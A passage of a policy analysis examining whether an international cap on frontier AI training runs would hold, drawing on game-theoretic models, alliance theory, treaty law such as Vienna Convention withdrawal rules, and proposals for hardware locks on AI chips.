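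How long the agreement lasts also depends on how much control each state expects to win without it. If the leader would get 55% of the control in a contested race instead of half, the follower gains less from the agreement, which then ends at month 10.8. If the leader would get 60%, it ends at month 2.9.

### How much weight can the model bear?

Month 18.9, when the agreement ends, is not a reliable figure for planning a treaty, because Gan chose both the cost of monitoring and the payoffs for illustration. The direction of the result is much more reliable. In every version he tries where the states start with any time to respond, they have less time after two years. Lengthening the period of rapid AI progress from 18 months to 36 moves the end of the agreement only from month 18.9 to month 19.1.

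A more serious doubt is whether overtaking the leader is enough for the follower to win. The game treats a breakout as decisive once the follower passes the leader's frozen level, but in the simulation behind the game, the leader can be overtaken and still finish first. If the follower breaks out on the first day and the leader notices nothing for the whole 36 months, the follower overtakes the leader but then has nobody to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader resumes on schedule and is still the first to build AI that outperforms human experts in every field, in month 39.6. A breakout is decisive only if the follower can use its temporary lead to do something like disable the leader's programme or weapons. If it can't, a follower as weak as this one has little reason to break out, and the leader has much more time than 12 months.

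Gan also assumes an implausibly large secret programme, in which the follower runs its entire normal research effort unnoticed. This would be very difficult with inspectors in its data centres. If the follower could hide only a tenth of that computing power, its own research would run at about a third of the speed. A rough calculation with Gan's equations then gives a catch-up time of about 18 months at the start of the pause and 11 months after two years, both well above the 6.89 months the agreement needs.

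Those two points make the model too pessimistic, but its assumed risk of catastrophe makes it too optimistic. The game assumes that a race carries a 40% risk, but in Gan's simulation a race from the start of the pause ends in catastrophe 80% of the time, against 2.3% if both states keep to the 36-month pause. At those risks, the threat to restart becomes believable only after 6.1 months, when both states have done enough safety research to make a race survivable. By month 10.4 the monitoring costs too much, so the agreement holds for only about four months.

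If a race carries a much lower risk, such as 28%, the agreement fails for the opposite reason. The leader would restart from the first day, but both states have less to gain from a pause and will not pay for much monitoring. The agreement lasts until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. For the agreement to last longer, governments would have to fear a race enough to pay for inspections, but still be willing to race if inspectors found a violation.

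The other parties might have a better option than an all-out race. Gan also simulates a leader facing a racing follower without any agreement. The risk of catastrophe is 80% if the leader races at full speed too, but 41% if it uses only 5% of its computing power to make its AI more capable and 25% for safety. A leader that answered a breakout with a slow restart like this would stay ahead at much less risk, and its threat to do so might be easier to believe. But the 41% figure depends on the assumption that whichever state finishes first ends the danger from the other's programme. Without that assumption, the risk is 86%. The game doesn't include a slow restart, so how much it would help deterrence remains open.

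Gan's game also has only two players and assumes that every finding of a violation is correct. With three capable states, one state's restart in response to another would threaten the third, which would then have its own reason to resume. If findings could be wrong, a false alarm could end a working agreement. However, states that expect to renew an agreement many times have more to lose by cheating than states in a single round, and Gan acknowledges that renewal could make cooperation easier than his results suggest.

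### Should the parties cap the chips as well?

If growing chip stocks shrink the window, the parties could freeze them by halting the production of AI chips or banning new data centres for as long as the cap on training lasts. The figures below are rough solutions to Gan's equations for a frozen stock. The last two rows count better algorithms as extra chips. One uses the 50% yearly gain that Rahman expects under a treaty that restricts research, and the other uses the threefold gain at the low end of Barnett's range.

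| What improves during the pause | Catch-up time at the start | Catch-up time after two years | How long the agreement can hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips double every six months (Gan's example) | 12 months | 6 months | 19 months |
| Nothing | 15 months | 15 months | No limit from this cause |
| Algorithms, by 1.5 times a year | 14 months | 11 months | About 6 years |
| Algorithms, by 3 times a year | 13 months | 7 months | About 2 years |

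A freeze on chips helps a great deal if the parties also slow research, but otherwise it helps little. It would also be one of the easier rules to enforce, because inspectors can count new chips at a handful of factories. A state that wanted more chips would have to build factories or data centres first, which takes far longer than reassigning chips it already has.

Forethought argues for a freeze because accumulated chips would make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Under Plan A, the world's computing power grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and a hundredfold again by 2040. The plan's designers estimate that ten times as many chips would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better successors, about five times as fast. By that estimate, an explosion that would have taken a year with 2030's chips would take about two weeks if the deal collapsed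 in 2033, and less than a day if it collapsed in 2040. More companies and countries would also have enough chips to attempt one, and each would have reason to fear that another was about to.

The estimate for 2040 is hard to believe. One reader of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take time however many chips a developer has. If it takes a week to learn whether an experiment worked, a year of research can't fit into a day. Under Gan's square-root rule, a hundred times as many chips would also make research only ten times as fast, not 25 times. But even a tenfold speedup would reduce a 12-month window to a few weeks or months, and the AI Futures Project itself warns that a very fast takeoff could follow once an agreement dissolves.

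Growing stocks of chips may have one benefit. In a companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), Gan studies a single developer that pauses and then resumes with more chips. The developer passes through the later, more dangerous stages faster, so it spends less time exposed to each. This can outweigh the risk added by waiting if the pause comes before about month 13 of the period of rapid progress. But Gan assumes that the danger of each step rises only in proportion to its speed. If danger rises faster than speed, a large stock of chips makes the period after a pause worse.

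The main argument against a freeze is that chips run the services people pay for, and some safety research needs a lot of computing power. Forethought also accepts that making AI more capable by adding chips is probably safer than doing it with new algorithms. Developers with plenty of chips can keep using large models that write out their reasoning in ordinary language, where people can check it, whereas a shortage gives them more reason to turn to smaller models that reason in strings of numbers nobody can read. New algorithms, unlike chips, also leak to secret projects.

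A freeze would also make hidden chips more important. Koopmanschap and Barten's rough upper bound is a million hidden chips, which is about 5% of the world's present stock but would be only 0.05% of a stock a hundred times larger. The parties therefore have to decide whether they fear a secret project with hidden chips more than a sudden breakout with declared ones.

Plan A proposes letting the stock of chips grow and promising to destroy it if the deal is broken. Each side places its data centres where the other can reach them. If one side breaks the deal, the other destroys the violator's chips and expects to lose its own. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out this threat, for much the same reason that a frightened leader might not restart a programme. On discovering an American breakout, China would have to choose between racing with its data centres intact and mutual destruction,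 in which both sides lose theirs. Both sides would still have chips in storage, in the old proportions, so mutual destruction would leave China with a tenth of America's computing power instead of more than half. The losses would also be immediate and enormous, particularly if factories and robots had to be destroyed too.

Forethought leans towards starting with a freeze, because it is easier to reverse. If the parties later need more chips, they can build them, though it would take a while. If they let the stock grow and then find that they can't verify its use, they would have to destroy very expensive data centres, which few governments would agree to. This argument is persuasive as long as the freeze comes early. Existing data centres can already break MIRI's limit within a day, so a freeze now would stop the problem from growing but wouldn't remove it.

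A freeze would also fix each country's present share of chips. In Gan's model, the leader has the most time to respond when the follower has few chips, so a freeze that left China with a tenth of America's stock would be good for stability. But China would have to accept the smaller share for as long as the treaty lasted, and the weaker party is more tempted to cheat. Letting China build up to nearer equality before the freeze would make the treaty easier to sign but would shorten the time the United States has to respond.

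## Would states outside the agreement act against a defector?

States that never joined the agreement also have reason to fear a breakout. A decisive American lead would leave France and India exposed as well as China, so France and India might help to stop an American breakout. Even a little outside help could matter. In Gan's example, a breakout stops being worthwhile once its chance of failure reaches about 32%. If the parties alone had a 25% chance of stopping it, an independent 9% chance that outsiders would stop it would raise the total to about 32%.

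But outsiders could also ignore the violation or help the violator. No outside state has faced this choice over a training run, so the evidence comes from theories of alliances, the history of earlier great powers, and researchers' judgements about who has leverage over AI.

### Why weaker states might unite

Much of the modern theory goes back to *Theory of International Politics* (1979), by the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz. No authority stands above states to protect them, a condition theorists call anarchy, so each has to look after its own safety. Waltz expected states to balance against any state that threatened to dominate. Wikisum's *Waltz*, an online summary of the book, quotes his view that "states prefer to join the weaker of two coalitions", because they want power only as a means to security. It also notes that he conceded the theory's predictions are indeterminate.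 Waltz expected balances to form repeatedly, but he could not say which state would act or when, and timing matters a great deal in a breakout.

Stephen Walt (1985) argued in *Alliance Formation and the Balance of World Power* that it is safer for states to curb a would-be hegemon early, because siding with the dominant power means trusting in its "continued benevolence". In *The origins of alliances*, Walt used diplomatic history and Middle Eastern alliances between 1955 and 1979 to argue that states balance against threats rather than against power alone. A state seems more threatening if it is strong, close, well armed for attack and apparently hostile. This would explain why Western Europe allied with the United States after 1945, although the United States was stronger than the Soviet Union.

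On Walt's account, the response to a breakout would depend on which state attempted it. Japan would presumably find a secret Chinese run more alarming than an American one of the same size. Breaking a treaty would make any state look more hostile, but its longtime allies might still accept its excuses.

A state can balance against a rival internally, by building up its own strength, or externally, by forming alliances. According to *Balancing in Neorealism* (Parent and Rosato, 2015), great powers over the past two centuries have consistently armed themselves and copied their rivals' military advances, but have typically avoided balancing through alliances.

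That is a problem for a cap that relies on outsiders, because few of them could balance internally in AI. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that countries behind the leaders may never catch up if AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Outsiders could arm in other ways, such as by building nuclear weapons, but most would need years. Within the response window they would have to rely on alliances, the method that great powers have used less. However, Parent and Rosato studied great powers, and weaker states may be more willing to seek allies because they have fewer alternatives.

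### Why they might not

Each outside state would prefer that others act against a violator. Suppose ten outside states would each lose 10 if a violator came to dominate the world. Each can impose an embargo that costs it 1 and lowers the violator's chance of success by three percentage points. If all ten did so, that chance would fall by 30 points, which is worth 3 to each of them. But a state acting alone gains only 0.3 at a cost of 1, and if the other nine act, it gains 2.7 without imposing an embargo itself. So all ten may wait for the others to act.

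This problem disappears for a state with enough leverage. In the same example, an outsider that could lower the violator's chance by more than ten points would do so even if no other state joined it. Fiammenghi (2011), in *The Security Curve and the Structure of International Politics*, draws a related distinction between balancing as something most states do and balancing as an outcome, which one state can achieve with enough effort even if every other state does nothing. For a cap, the actions of a few well-placed outsiders therefore matter more than how most governments would vote.

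Some states bandwagon, siding with a threatening state instead of balancing against it. Wikisum's *Walt*, a summary of *The Origins of Alliances*, says states may do this in several circumstances, such as when they hope to appease the threat, have no allies available, or face a war that has already begun. Schweller (1994), in *Bandwagoning for Profit*, objects that this makes bandwagoning look like mere surrender, when states often join the stronger side because they expect a share of the gains. A state that successfully broke the cap might have a great deal to share, including medicines, cheap machine labour and military protection.

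Fiammenghi combines the two reactions into one curve. As a state grows stronger, it at first becomes safer, because it can attract allies and deter rivals. Beyond a certain point, its strength frightens others into opposing it, which makes it less safe. If it grows so strong that no coalition could defeat it, its opponents have no choice but to bandwagon, and it is safe again. Superintelligence could bring a state to this last stage. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that a decisive advantage could replace anarchy among states with hierarchy.

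A breakout might also move through the dangerous middle stage very quickly. In Gan's example, a follower overtakes the leader within 12 months of breaking out, and much of that time could pass before anyone notices the breakout. Outsiders would have only the remaining months to recognise the threat, agree on a response and carry it out.

Coalitions have often taken longer to form. Prussia and Austria supplied troops for Napoleon's invasion of Russia in 1812 and turned against him only in 1813, after the invasion had failed. According to Fiammenghi, the historian Paul Schroeder denies that balancing was the most common response to a threat. Other scholars describe states that hid from a threat or left other states to deal with it.

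MIRI is more hopeful. Its paper *The Coalition* (2025) lists rivals that united against an urgent danger, from Athens and Sparta against Persia to the United States and the Soviet Union against Nazi Germany. These cases show that deep hostility need not prevent cooperation, but rivals can be slow to unite. The Soviet Union had a pact with Hitler until he attacked it in June 1941, nearly two years into the war, and China's Nationalists and Communists came to terms about five years after Japan seized Manchuria. The coalition against the Islamic State formed within about three months of the fall of Mosul in 2014, but its enemy had no powerful friends. The list also covers only coalitions that formed, so it can't be used to estimate how often rivals failed to unite.

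MIRI does not expect a coalition to deter everyone. It thinks some governments and companies want superintelligence too much to respond to threats, so others would have to make it impossible for them to build it. If so, states outside the agreement could help by physically preventing a defector from building it, but their disapproval would matter little.

### Which outsiders could act within months?

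What an uncommitted state could prevent depends on what it controls. The timings below are rough judgements.

| What the state has | What it could do against a violator | When this would take effect | What it could do for a violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A vital part of the chip supply | Stop deliveries | Months for new chips; no effect on installed ones | Keep supplying it |
| Nuclear weapons | Threaten an attack | At once, if the violator believes it | Shelter its data centres from attack |
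| Many AI chips | Cut off the violator's access or lend chips to the other parties | Days to weeks | Lend it chips |
| None of these | Join sanctions, share intelligence, refuse to host work | Intelligence might help at once; sanctions take years | Host a small site or its researchers |

Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands could all damage a violator's AI programme by refusing to sell to it, but at different speeds. Losing Taiwanese processors or South Korean memory would hurt the violator soon, while losing new Dutch chip-making machines would take longer to reduce its supply of chips. In Gan's example, a follower that could add no chips from the first day of its breakout would still catch up, but in about 15 months instead of 12.

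States that use this leverage also lose it, because they push the target to become self-sufficient. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025), which assumes no international agreement and examines scenarios of very rapid AI progress, concludes that these states could delay a superpower's programme, but predicts that the superpower would develop its own supply chain within a handful of years. A government that planned a breakout well ahead would probably build its own supply chain or stockpile chips first.

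Export restrictions already limit what chip-supplying countries sell to China, so they have less left to threaten it with. They could do more harm to American AI, but Taiwan and South Korea depend on the United States for protection. Anton Leicht, who writes on AI and geopolitics, accepts in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* that chip-supplying countries have real leverage, but calls its use "economically suicidal". He thinks they might use it anyway if AI left them desperate. That is possible, but a state considering a violation would be unlikely to expect it.

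Nuclear-armed states outside the agreement could act against a defector faster than anyone else, but they probably wouldn't. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls their possible red lines "both hazy and terminal". They are hazy because nobody knows which advance in AI would justify an attack, and terminal because a state can't carry out a nuclear threat in small steps. A published FLOP limit would make the line less hazy, but an outsider such as France would still not risk its own destruction over a run slightly above the limit, and other governments know this.

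An outsider's nuclear weapons would be a poor threat against a training run, but they could help a violator protect one. If a violator trained its model in a nuclear-armed country that had never accepted the cap, the other parties could not bomb the data centre without risking a nuclear response from the host.

States that host many chips have the most immediate influence. A host could cut the power to a data centre that a violator was renting, even if a foreign company owned the machines. A host could also help a violator by lending it chips. Doubling the violator's supply would halve the time it needed for a run, provided the sites could train one model together without losing much efficiency.

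The host's decision might depend on which power it relies on. In an analysis of countries outside its proposed treaty, MIRI expects most states with many advanced chips to depend heavily on trade and technology from the United States, China or both. This gives the two powers considerable influence over these states while both support the cap. But if one power breaks the cap, it can use its influence to demand help from the states that depend on it.

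Most countries have none of these advantages. They can still report a suspicious warehouse, arrest chip smugglers or refuse entry to a violator's engineers, and a single tip could be more useful than a year of sanctions. Otherwise, their actions matter mainly when many of them act.

### Could the middle powers combine?

In late 2025, researchers at Conjecture, a London AI company, and ControlAI, a campaign group, proposed organising such countries beforehand. Their coalition would consist of middle powers, states with some international influence but no realistic chance of winning an AI race. It would try to deter any state, including a superpower, from building superintelligence, and it could begin without a superpower's consent.

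The agreement would take effect once its members had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. By 2024 figures, the European Union and India together would just pass both thresholds. That coalition would include the Netherlands but not Taiwan or South Korea, so the agreement could take effect without its members controlling the supply of processors or memory.

Members would control exports of AI hardware and software to outsiders and restrict imports of outsiders' AI services. They would also agree in advance on red lines for AI research, each with its own penalty. The penalties would increase with the danger of the line crossed, from stricter export controls to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. In extreme cases, members would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

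All members would impose each penalty together. This would help with the free-riding in the earlier example, because each state would know that the other nine were acting too. It would also spread the target's retaliation among them. As the coalition grew, states would lose more by staying out, and each superpower could badly weaken its rival by joining. The designers hope the superpowers would eventually prefer cooperation to racing.

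The plan's weak point is that a superpower can press the members one at a time. A reader of the proposal objected that the United States has many ways to make leaving early attractive to a single country. In the example with ten states, if nine members keep up their embargoes, the tenth saves 1 by leaving and loses only 0.3 in safety, so it gains 0.7 even if the superpower offers nothing. A penalty of 0.8 for leaving would keep it in the embargo until the superpower offered a trade deal worth more than 0.1.

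Amadori, one of the proposal's designers, said this was a good point that the first version had not addressed. He suggested very heavy penalties for leaving, but thought the coalition would ultimately depend on its members' deep conviction that superintelligence endangered them. He thought a government would be hard to bribe if it expected a superpower with superintelligence to dismantle its state. The same reader doubted that economic pressure would work if leaders thought superintelligence was only two to five years away. Amadori replied that severe economic measures might still slow a superpower and give members time to prepare a military deterrent.

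Leicht calls the plan admirably honest about what it would take to influence a superpower, but impossible to win support for. He thinks members would have no graceful way to back out and would gain a lot by breaking ranks. He also doubts that overstretched governments would use their limited influence on a global mission. These are political judgements rather than findings, and they could change if the public became frightened enough, but no such coalition exists at present.

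If the United States and China agreed to a cap, a middle-power coalition would have an easier job. Instead of having to force both superpowers to stop, it could promise to side against whichever one broke the cap, and it would have the other's support. The violator could still threaten coalition members separately, but the other superpower could compensate them. This use goes beyond the original proposal, which does not assume that superpowers will cooperate at first.

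### Betting on the winner

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, an earlier paper by the same authors, describes what middle powers might do if they could not act together. In the "Vassal's Wager", a weaker state allies with one superpower and hopes that superpower wins the AI race. For the wager to succeed, the superpower must be the first to develop overwhelming AI capabilities, keep control of its systems and avoid a war with its rivals. It must then choose to respect the weaker state's sovereignty, although nothing could force it to.

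Siding with a violator is a poor bet for an ally, even on generous assumptions. If the violator has a 50% chance of being first, an 80% chance of keeping control, an 80% chance of avoiding war and a 50% chance of treating its ally well (all illustrative figures), the bet succeeds 16% of the time. The odds improve as the violator's lead grows. If it has a 90% chance of being first, the bet succeeds 29% of the time. A violator would therefore attract more allies as it became harder to stop.

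Staying neutral is also risky. If the violator wins, it will have as much power over a neutral state as over an ally, and may have less reason to treat the neutral state well. A state outside the agreement therefore has to weigh how much better the violator would treat an ally against the risks of siding with it. The other parties might punish the outside state, and its help might enable the violator to win and later dominate it.

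Some analysts treat alignment with a superpower as a reasonable strategy. Chatham House, the London foreign policy institute, describes a scenario in which countries commit fully to one superpower's AI in return for guaranteed access and security. Forethought advises middle powers to help the United States stay ahead of China in exchange for access to frontier AI. It also advises them to keep nuclear forces that could survive an attack, for leverage. This advice is meant for a world in which the AI race continues, but a government that followed it would already be aligned with the United States if the United States broke the agreement.

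A violator's promise to share power after victory is hard to believe. According to Wikisum, Walt argues that alliances against a threat are naturally credible because each member joins to protect itself, whereas a dominant state must make a sacrifice to convince weaker partners that it won't turn on them later. Forethought mentions putting American data centres where they would be easy to attack, but a violator in the middle of a breakout would be reluctant to do that. It could offer money or chips immediately, but these wouldn't be enough for a state that feared for its independence.

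*In the Race for AI Supremacy, Can Countries Stay Neutral?* (Leicht, 2025) argues that middle powers can bargain with both superpowers if the superpowers treat AI mainly as a product to sell. If the superpowers treat it as a weapon and share it only with trusted friends, middle powers must pick a patron. A breakout would probably push the world towards the second situation, because both the violator and the states opposing it would want to guard their best systems.

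Governments already trade political support for AI access. In 2026, the United States relaxed its chip restrictions on the United Arab Emirates after the Emirates supported it in the conflict with Iran, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *29 Countries Agree to Establish World AI Cooperation Organization*. China first proposed that organisation in 2025, and its founding members include Russia, Brazil and ten African countries. Their membership suggests that many governments want a place in a great power's AI plans and are not organising against one, though it hardly commits them to supporting China if it breaks the cap.

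### How outsiders could undermine the cap

Uncommitted states could weaken the cap without taking a side. In its analysis of non-parties, MIRI worries that a party could secretly move forbidden research to a country that inspectors never visit. Researchers could also leave on their own. Even a few could greatly strengthen a small programme in the country they move to, and MIRI expects parties to resent losing them.

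A non-party could also break up the agreement by making real progress in AI. MIRI expects other states to try sabotage if a non-party seemed able to reach superintelligence first. But parties that still had their own chips and doubted that sabotage would work might abandon the cap and race too, even if the non-party never reached superintelligence or intended to.

Cheaper and less cautious competitors abroad would also lead companies in the member states to oppose the cap. Every country outside the agreement makes monitoring more expensive, which makes joining less attractive, particularly for small countries that would join early.

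MIRI mainly proposes denying chips to countries outside the agreement. It argues that if China, the United States and their close allies all took part, no other country could realistically produce the most advanced AI hardware. Outsiders' existing chips would gradually fail or become obsolete. The draft treaty would also forbid the parties' citizens from funding or assisting banned research anywhere, and MIRI wants researchers who move abroad to evade the rules to risk arrest. MIRI also proposes paying former AI developers to do safer work, which would also make them more expensive for a rogue state to hire.

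Better algorithms could offset much of the decline in hardware. If an outsider lost 10% of its chips each year while its algorithms improved at Rahman's rate of 50%, its effective computing power would still grow by 35% a year. MIRI accepts that progress outside the coalition could eventually overcome the parties' advantage in chips, though it thinks this would take a country with few chips many years.

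MIRI proposes attracting outsiders with supervised access to the members' computing clusters, technical help and a smaller share of the monitoring costs. States that stayed out could not buy controlled chips, and the parties would ban imports of their AI services. The draft by Scher and colleagues would let states with particular leverage over AI join the Executive Council, which might appeal to a country like the Netherlands more than access to the clusters would.

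The penalties could push some outside states towards the violator. If states balance against threats, as Walt argues, some outsiders may feel most threatened by a coalition of superpowers that withholds chips and reserves the right to bomb data centres. A violator could then present itself as their liberator and offer its models to everyone. Fiammenghi considers the possibility that dominant states avoid opposition by benefiting their potential opponents, and sharing AI would be an unusually generous way to do so. The rewards in MIRI's plan may therefore do more than the penalties to keep outsiders from helping a violator.

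### When would an outsider deter?

A state outside the agreement deters a breakout only if the violator expects it to act before the violator can ignore the consequences. The state is most likely to act when it controls something the violator needs at once, such as a data centre the violator rents, and sees the violator as a threat to its independence. It must also be protected against retaliation, which in practice requires the support of another superpower. A host that depended on China for trade and security might well cut off the United States if it broke the cap, but few states would cut off their own patron.

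Outside states are more likely to stay neutral when the breach looks small, the evidence is doubtful, or they expect others to take on the burden of responding. This would usually be true of a training run just above the limit. The parties should probably assume that most outside states would stay neutral in the first months of any breakout, because governments take time to decide.

An outside state helps a violator when it gets something valuable immediately, already depends on the violator, or thinks the violator will win anyway. In Gan's example, chips double every six months, so an outsider that doubled a follower's chips would move it six months ahead. The agreement would then last until about month 13 instead of month 18.9. If the other parties thought such help was possible, they would have to plan for this shorter time, even if the outsider had promised nothing.

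A host could reduce this uncertainty by publishing a rule in advance that it will cut off any customer that breaks the cap, and the parties could promise to cover the host's losses. The rule would deter a state more effectively than a vague expectation of balancing, because the state would know about it before deciding whether to break the cap. The host would also find the rule easier to announce while no superpower was demanding an exception.

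## Does the threat from other states survive once the cooperating states are bound?

A cap requires the strongest rivals of a would-be violator to stop training larger models. The worry that this makes a breakout safer runs in four steps:

1. A state planning a breakout fears that other states will scale up their own training or unite against it.
2. A state that joins the cap promises not to scale up.
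3. The answer to a breakout therefore comes later, or is weaker, than it would have been without the cap.
4. A breakout is therefore safer for the state that attempts it.

Nobody seems to have published a direct analysis of this argument. Gan's game has only two states, both inside the agreement. Hendrycks and colleagues describe deterrence among states that have not bound themselves. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers states outside an agreement, but as rivals that might overtake its members rather than as a check on a member that cheats. Any answer has to combine these analyses, so it is less certain than any one of them.

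The argument also leaves out states outside the cap, which might still be able to threaten a member even if the other members no longer can.

### What do states fear before there is a cap?

Fear of rivals does not stop states from trying to get ahead today, but a decisive lead is hard to gain while everyone else is advancing too. Rivals now prevent such a lead without having to detect anything or make a decision, whereas under a cap they must notice a breakout, believe the evidence and order their own large training runs to restart. The worry that a cap weakens the threat from other states is therefore correct, because the cap replaces a race already under way with one that the other parties only threaten to start.

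In exchange, the bound states have computing power in reserve. In Gan's model, a developer at full speed devotes half its computing power to making its AI more capable, so it has limited room to speed up when a rival does. A state that complies with a pause devotes none to this and could switch half back. The reserve helps only if the state is free to use it and does so in time.

A limit on training runs doesn't restrict alliances, so a state that breaks it can still fear that others will unite against it. The parties keep their armed forces, intelligence services and trade, and can still impose sanctions or sabotage a data centre. A treaty may even make it easier for them to unite, since they know in advance what they are supposed to oppose. The worry is therefore mainly that the threat to restart training won't survive.

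### When may a bound state train again?

A state bound only by law can restart large training runs as soon as it decides to ignore the treaty, but it may also be able to restart them lawfully. The main rule is in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969), the general code for agreements between states. It applies when a party commits a "material breach", which means repudiating the treaty or violating a provision essential to its purpose. In a two-party treaty, the other party may then suspend or end the treaty. If there are more parties, the rest may do so by unanimous agreement. A single party may also suspend its own obligations if the breach radically changes every party's position. Lawyers often cite disarmament treaties as an example of this last case, and a training cap would fit too, since each state complies on the understanding that the others do.

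The Vienna Convention's rule on material breach works well when the breach is large. If a training run only slightly exceeded the limit, the violator could argue that the breach was not material, and a party that restarted its own large runs anyway might look like the one that destroyed the treaty. The United States has never ratified the convention, though it accepts many of its provisions as customary law.

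Article 65 could also delay the response. A state that invokes a breach must normally notify the other parties and allow at least three months for objections. The article makes an exception for cases of special urgency, and a breakout would surely be one, but the violator could dispute that too. Any wait uses up part of the response window, which in Gan's example starts at 12 months and shrinks as chips accumulate. The table shows what would happen if the injured state, the one whose rival has broken the cap, had to wait after discovering a breakout. The three- and four-month figures are interpolated from Gan's results.

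| Wait before the injured state may train | Where the waiting time comes from | Last month in which Gan's agreement holds |
|---|---|---|
| None | Immediate suspension | 18.9 |
| 3 months | Normal minimum under Article 65 | About 7 |
| 4 months | Finke's notice period for withdrawal | About 4 |
| 6 months | Notice period in the Miotti and Wasil draft | It never holds |
| 12 months | Notice period in MIRI's draft | It never holds |

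If withdrawal were the only lawful way to restart, the threat to restart would deter very little. A government facing an open breakout would probably restart first and argue about the law later, but a treaty right to suspend the cap immediately would let it prepare more openly, for instance by arranging with companies to take back their chips. Negotiators could include such a right, similar to the escalator clauses in interwar naval treaties, which let parties exceed agreed limits.

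By contrast, the measures that the Executive Council in MIRI's draft can take after a violation do not include letting the other parties resume training. A party may withdraw on 12 months' notice, but during that time it must hand over its large chip clusters and advanced chip-making equipment or make them permanently inoperable. Scher and colleagues say they did not readily find so strong a requirement in earlier treaties. The rule blocks states that want to leave to respond to another state's breakout as well as those that want to leave to race.

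The Council could amend the agreement to allow a restart, but only by consensus, so the United States or China could block an amendment aimed at its own breakout. The draft's articles on disputes and withdrawal don't mention suspension after a breach, so an injured state might still rely on the general rule in Article 60.

This design fits MIRI's view of the danger. If a race to superintelligence would end in human extinction, answering one forbidden project with another would only make things worse. Under MIRI's draft, a violator therefore has less reason to fear that others will scale up and more reason to fear that they will attack its data centres. The draft relies on the threat of attack even after a state leaves, because a former party that pursues superintelligence remains a lawful target under the agreement.

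### How much notice should a state give?

A state that withdraws lawfully before training at least warns the others. If all parties have the same right to leave and keep their chips, the others can give notice the next day and be free to train almost as soon as it is. Lawful withdrawal is therefore a poor way to get a head start, unless the withdrawing state uses the notice period to prepare and the others don't.

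Finke recommends a four-month notice period for leaving the agreement, based on how quickly companies build data centres. He assumes that China and the members of NATO have signed an agreement that limits training computation, but that no party can remotely stop another's chips. In his scenario, a non-signatory that had been far behind obtains enough chips for a training run at the limit and starts building a site for them. The signatories should be able to leave soon enough to stay ahead of it. The fastest planned construction time for a gigawatt-scale data centre is 12 months, but one frontier facility took only about four months.

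Four months is fairly short for a treaty: it would be at the 28th percentile among the 86 international agreements in a study that Finke cites. He recommends a withdrawal clause largely because of the outside state. He would leave it out if no non-signatory had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI, because withdrawals from earlier treaties have led to disputes.

States might still be able to leave a treaty that has no withdrawal clause. Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention, a party generally can't withdraw from such a treaty unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. Article 62 also allows withdrawal in narrow circumstances after an unforeseen fundamental change. Finke says such changes are hard to anticipate, but gives as one likely example a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of developing more advanced AI than the signatories.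 Progress by a state outside the treaty could therefore allow the parties to leave the cap.

Construction time is a sensible guide for the high limit Finke has in mind, which is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a current frontier run, but not for MIRI's limit, because the thousand H100s that could reach it in a month would fit in an existing building. Finke acknowledges that construction could take less time for the smallest facilities an agreement restricts. His scenario also differs from a secret breakout by a party to the agreement, in which the violator may have finished building before anyone finds out.

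### Monitored chips and locked chips

The legal right to restart is of little use to a state whose chips are locked against running the job. *Part III* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) has the most useful discussion of this problem. It is the last part of a series on "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees" for ARIA, a British research funding agency. The series proposes attaching a tamper-resistant processor to each AI chip, which could prove what the chip had been doing or block certain uses.

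Aarne and Petrie compare two kinds of agreement built on this technology. In a verification-based agreement, the processors only report, and states enforce the rules by threatening to retaliate, most likely by abandoning the limits too. In a ruleset-based agreement, the chips enforce the rules. A chip might block the training of a model above a set size, for example, and would accept new rules only if all or most of the parties had signed them with a cryptographic key.

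Aarne and Petrie conclude that an agreement based on verification alone would probably be more stable than one that locks each state's chips with a ruleset, provided that it addresses the risks that led states to sign it. A ruleset does prevent a state from simply changing its mind and starting to train. But if one state secretly found a way around the rules on its own chips, its rivals might discover this and still be unable to respond, because their chips would remain locked. They would have to find their own way around the rules, since the violator could refuse to sign an update that released them. Under verification alone, the rivals could restart training as soon as they detected the breach.

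They support this with a simple model of two rival blocs. Keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each bloc, and both losing a race and suffering a catastrophe are worth 0. Let V be the value of winning the race, h the chance that the race ends in catastrophe, and q the chance that the bloc which cheats first would win if there were no catastrophe. The agreement is stable when

$$V(1-h)\,q < 1$$

If winning is worth 1.5 and the risk of catastrophe is 10%, a bloc should comply unless its chance of winning, q, is above about 74%. If winning is worth 2, the limit falls to about 56%. Fast detection keeps q close to one half because the other bloc restarts almost immediately, but locks can raise it. With winning worth 1.5, a violator that escaped the locks and had an 85% chance of winning would get 1.15 from breaking an agreement, more than it would get from complying. The 85% is illustrative, since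 Aarne and Petrie don't estimate q for either kind of agreement.

By their formula, a high enough risk of catastrophe deters even a bloc that is certain to win a race that ends without catastrophe. The risk must be above 1 − 1/V, which is one third when winning is worth 1.5. (The paper prints this threshold as 1/V, apparently by mistake.)

The model assumes that the other bloc always responds by racing. This is easy to justify if defeat is as bad as catastrophe, because the injured bloc then has nothing to lose. But Aarne and Petrie admit that states would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. Even with unlocked chips that let it restart, an injured state might then wait, as it does in Gan's game when a race looks dangerous enough.

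Verification also leaves every party with chips that it could suddenly use for forbidden training, so a race could be extremely fast if the agreement collapsed. Aarne and Petrie therefore see a stronger case for locks if a few hours of unrestricted training could give a state a decisive advantage or cause a catastrophe, because even an immediate restart would then be too late. They don't think this scenario is plausible at present.

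### Who can release the chips?

Scher and colleagues mention several stronger controls that MIRI's draft doesn't require but that parties could add. The United States and China could install switches in each other's data centres that would permanently shut the centres down. New chips could need approval from several parties to keep working. Or the parties could put important data centres in third countries, which could seize or destroy them if the owner left the agreement.

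All three would make the injured state's response to a violator that used declared chips much stronger, because the injured state could shut down the forbidden run without firing a missile. But the violator could use the same controls, as the table shows.

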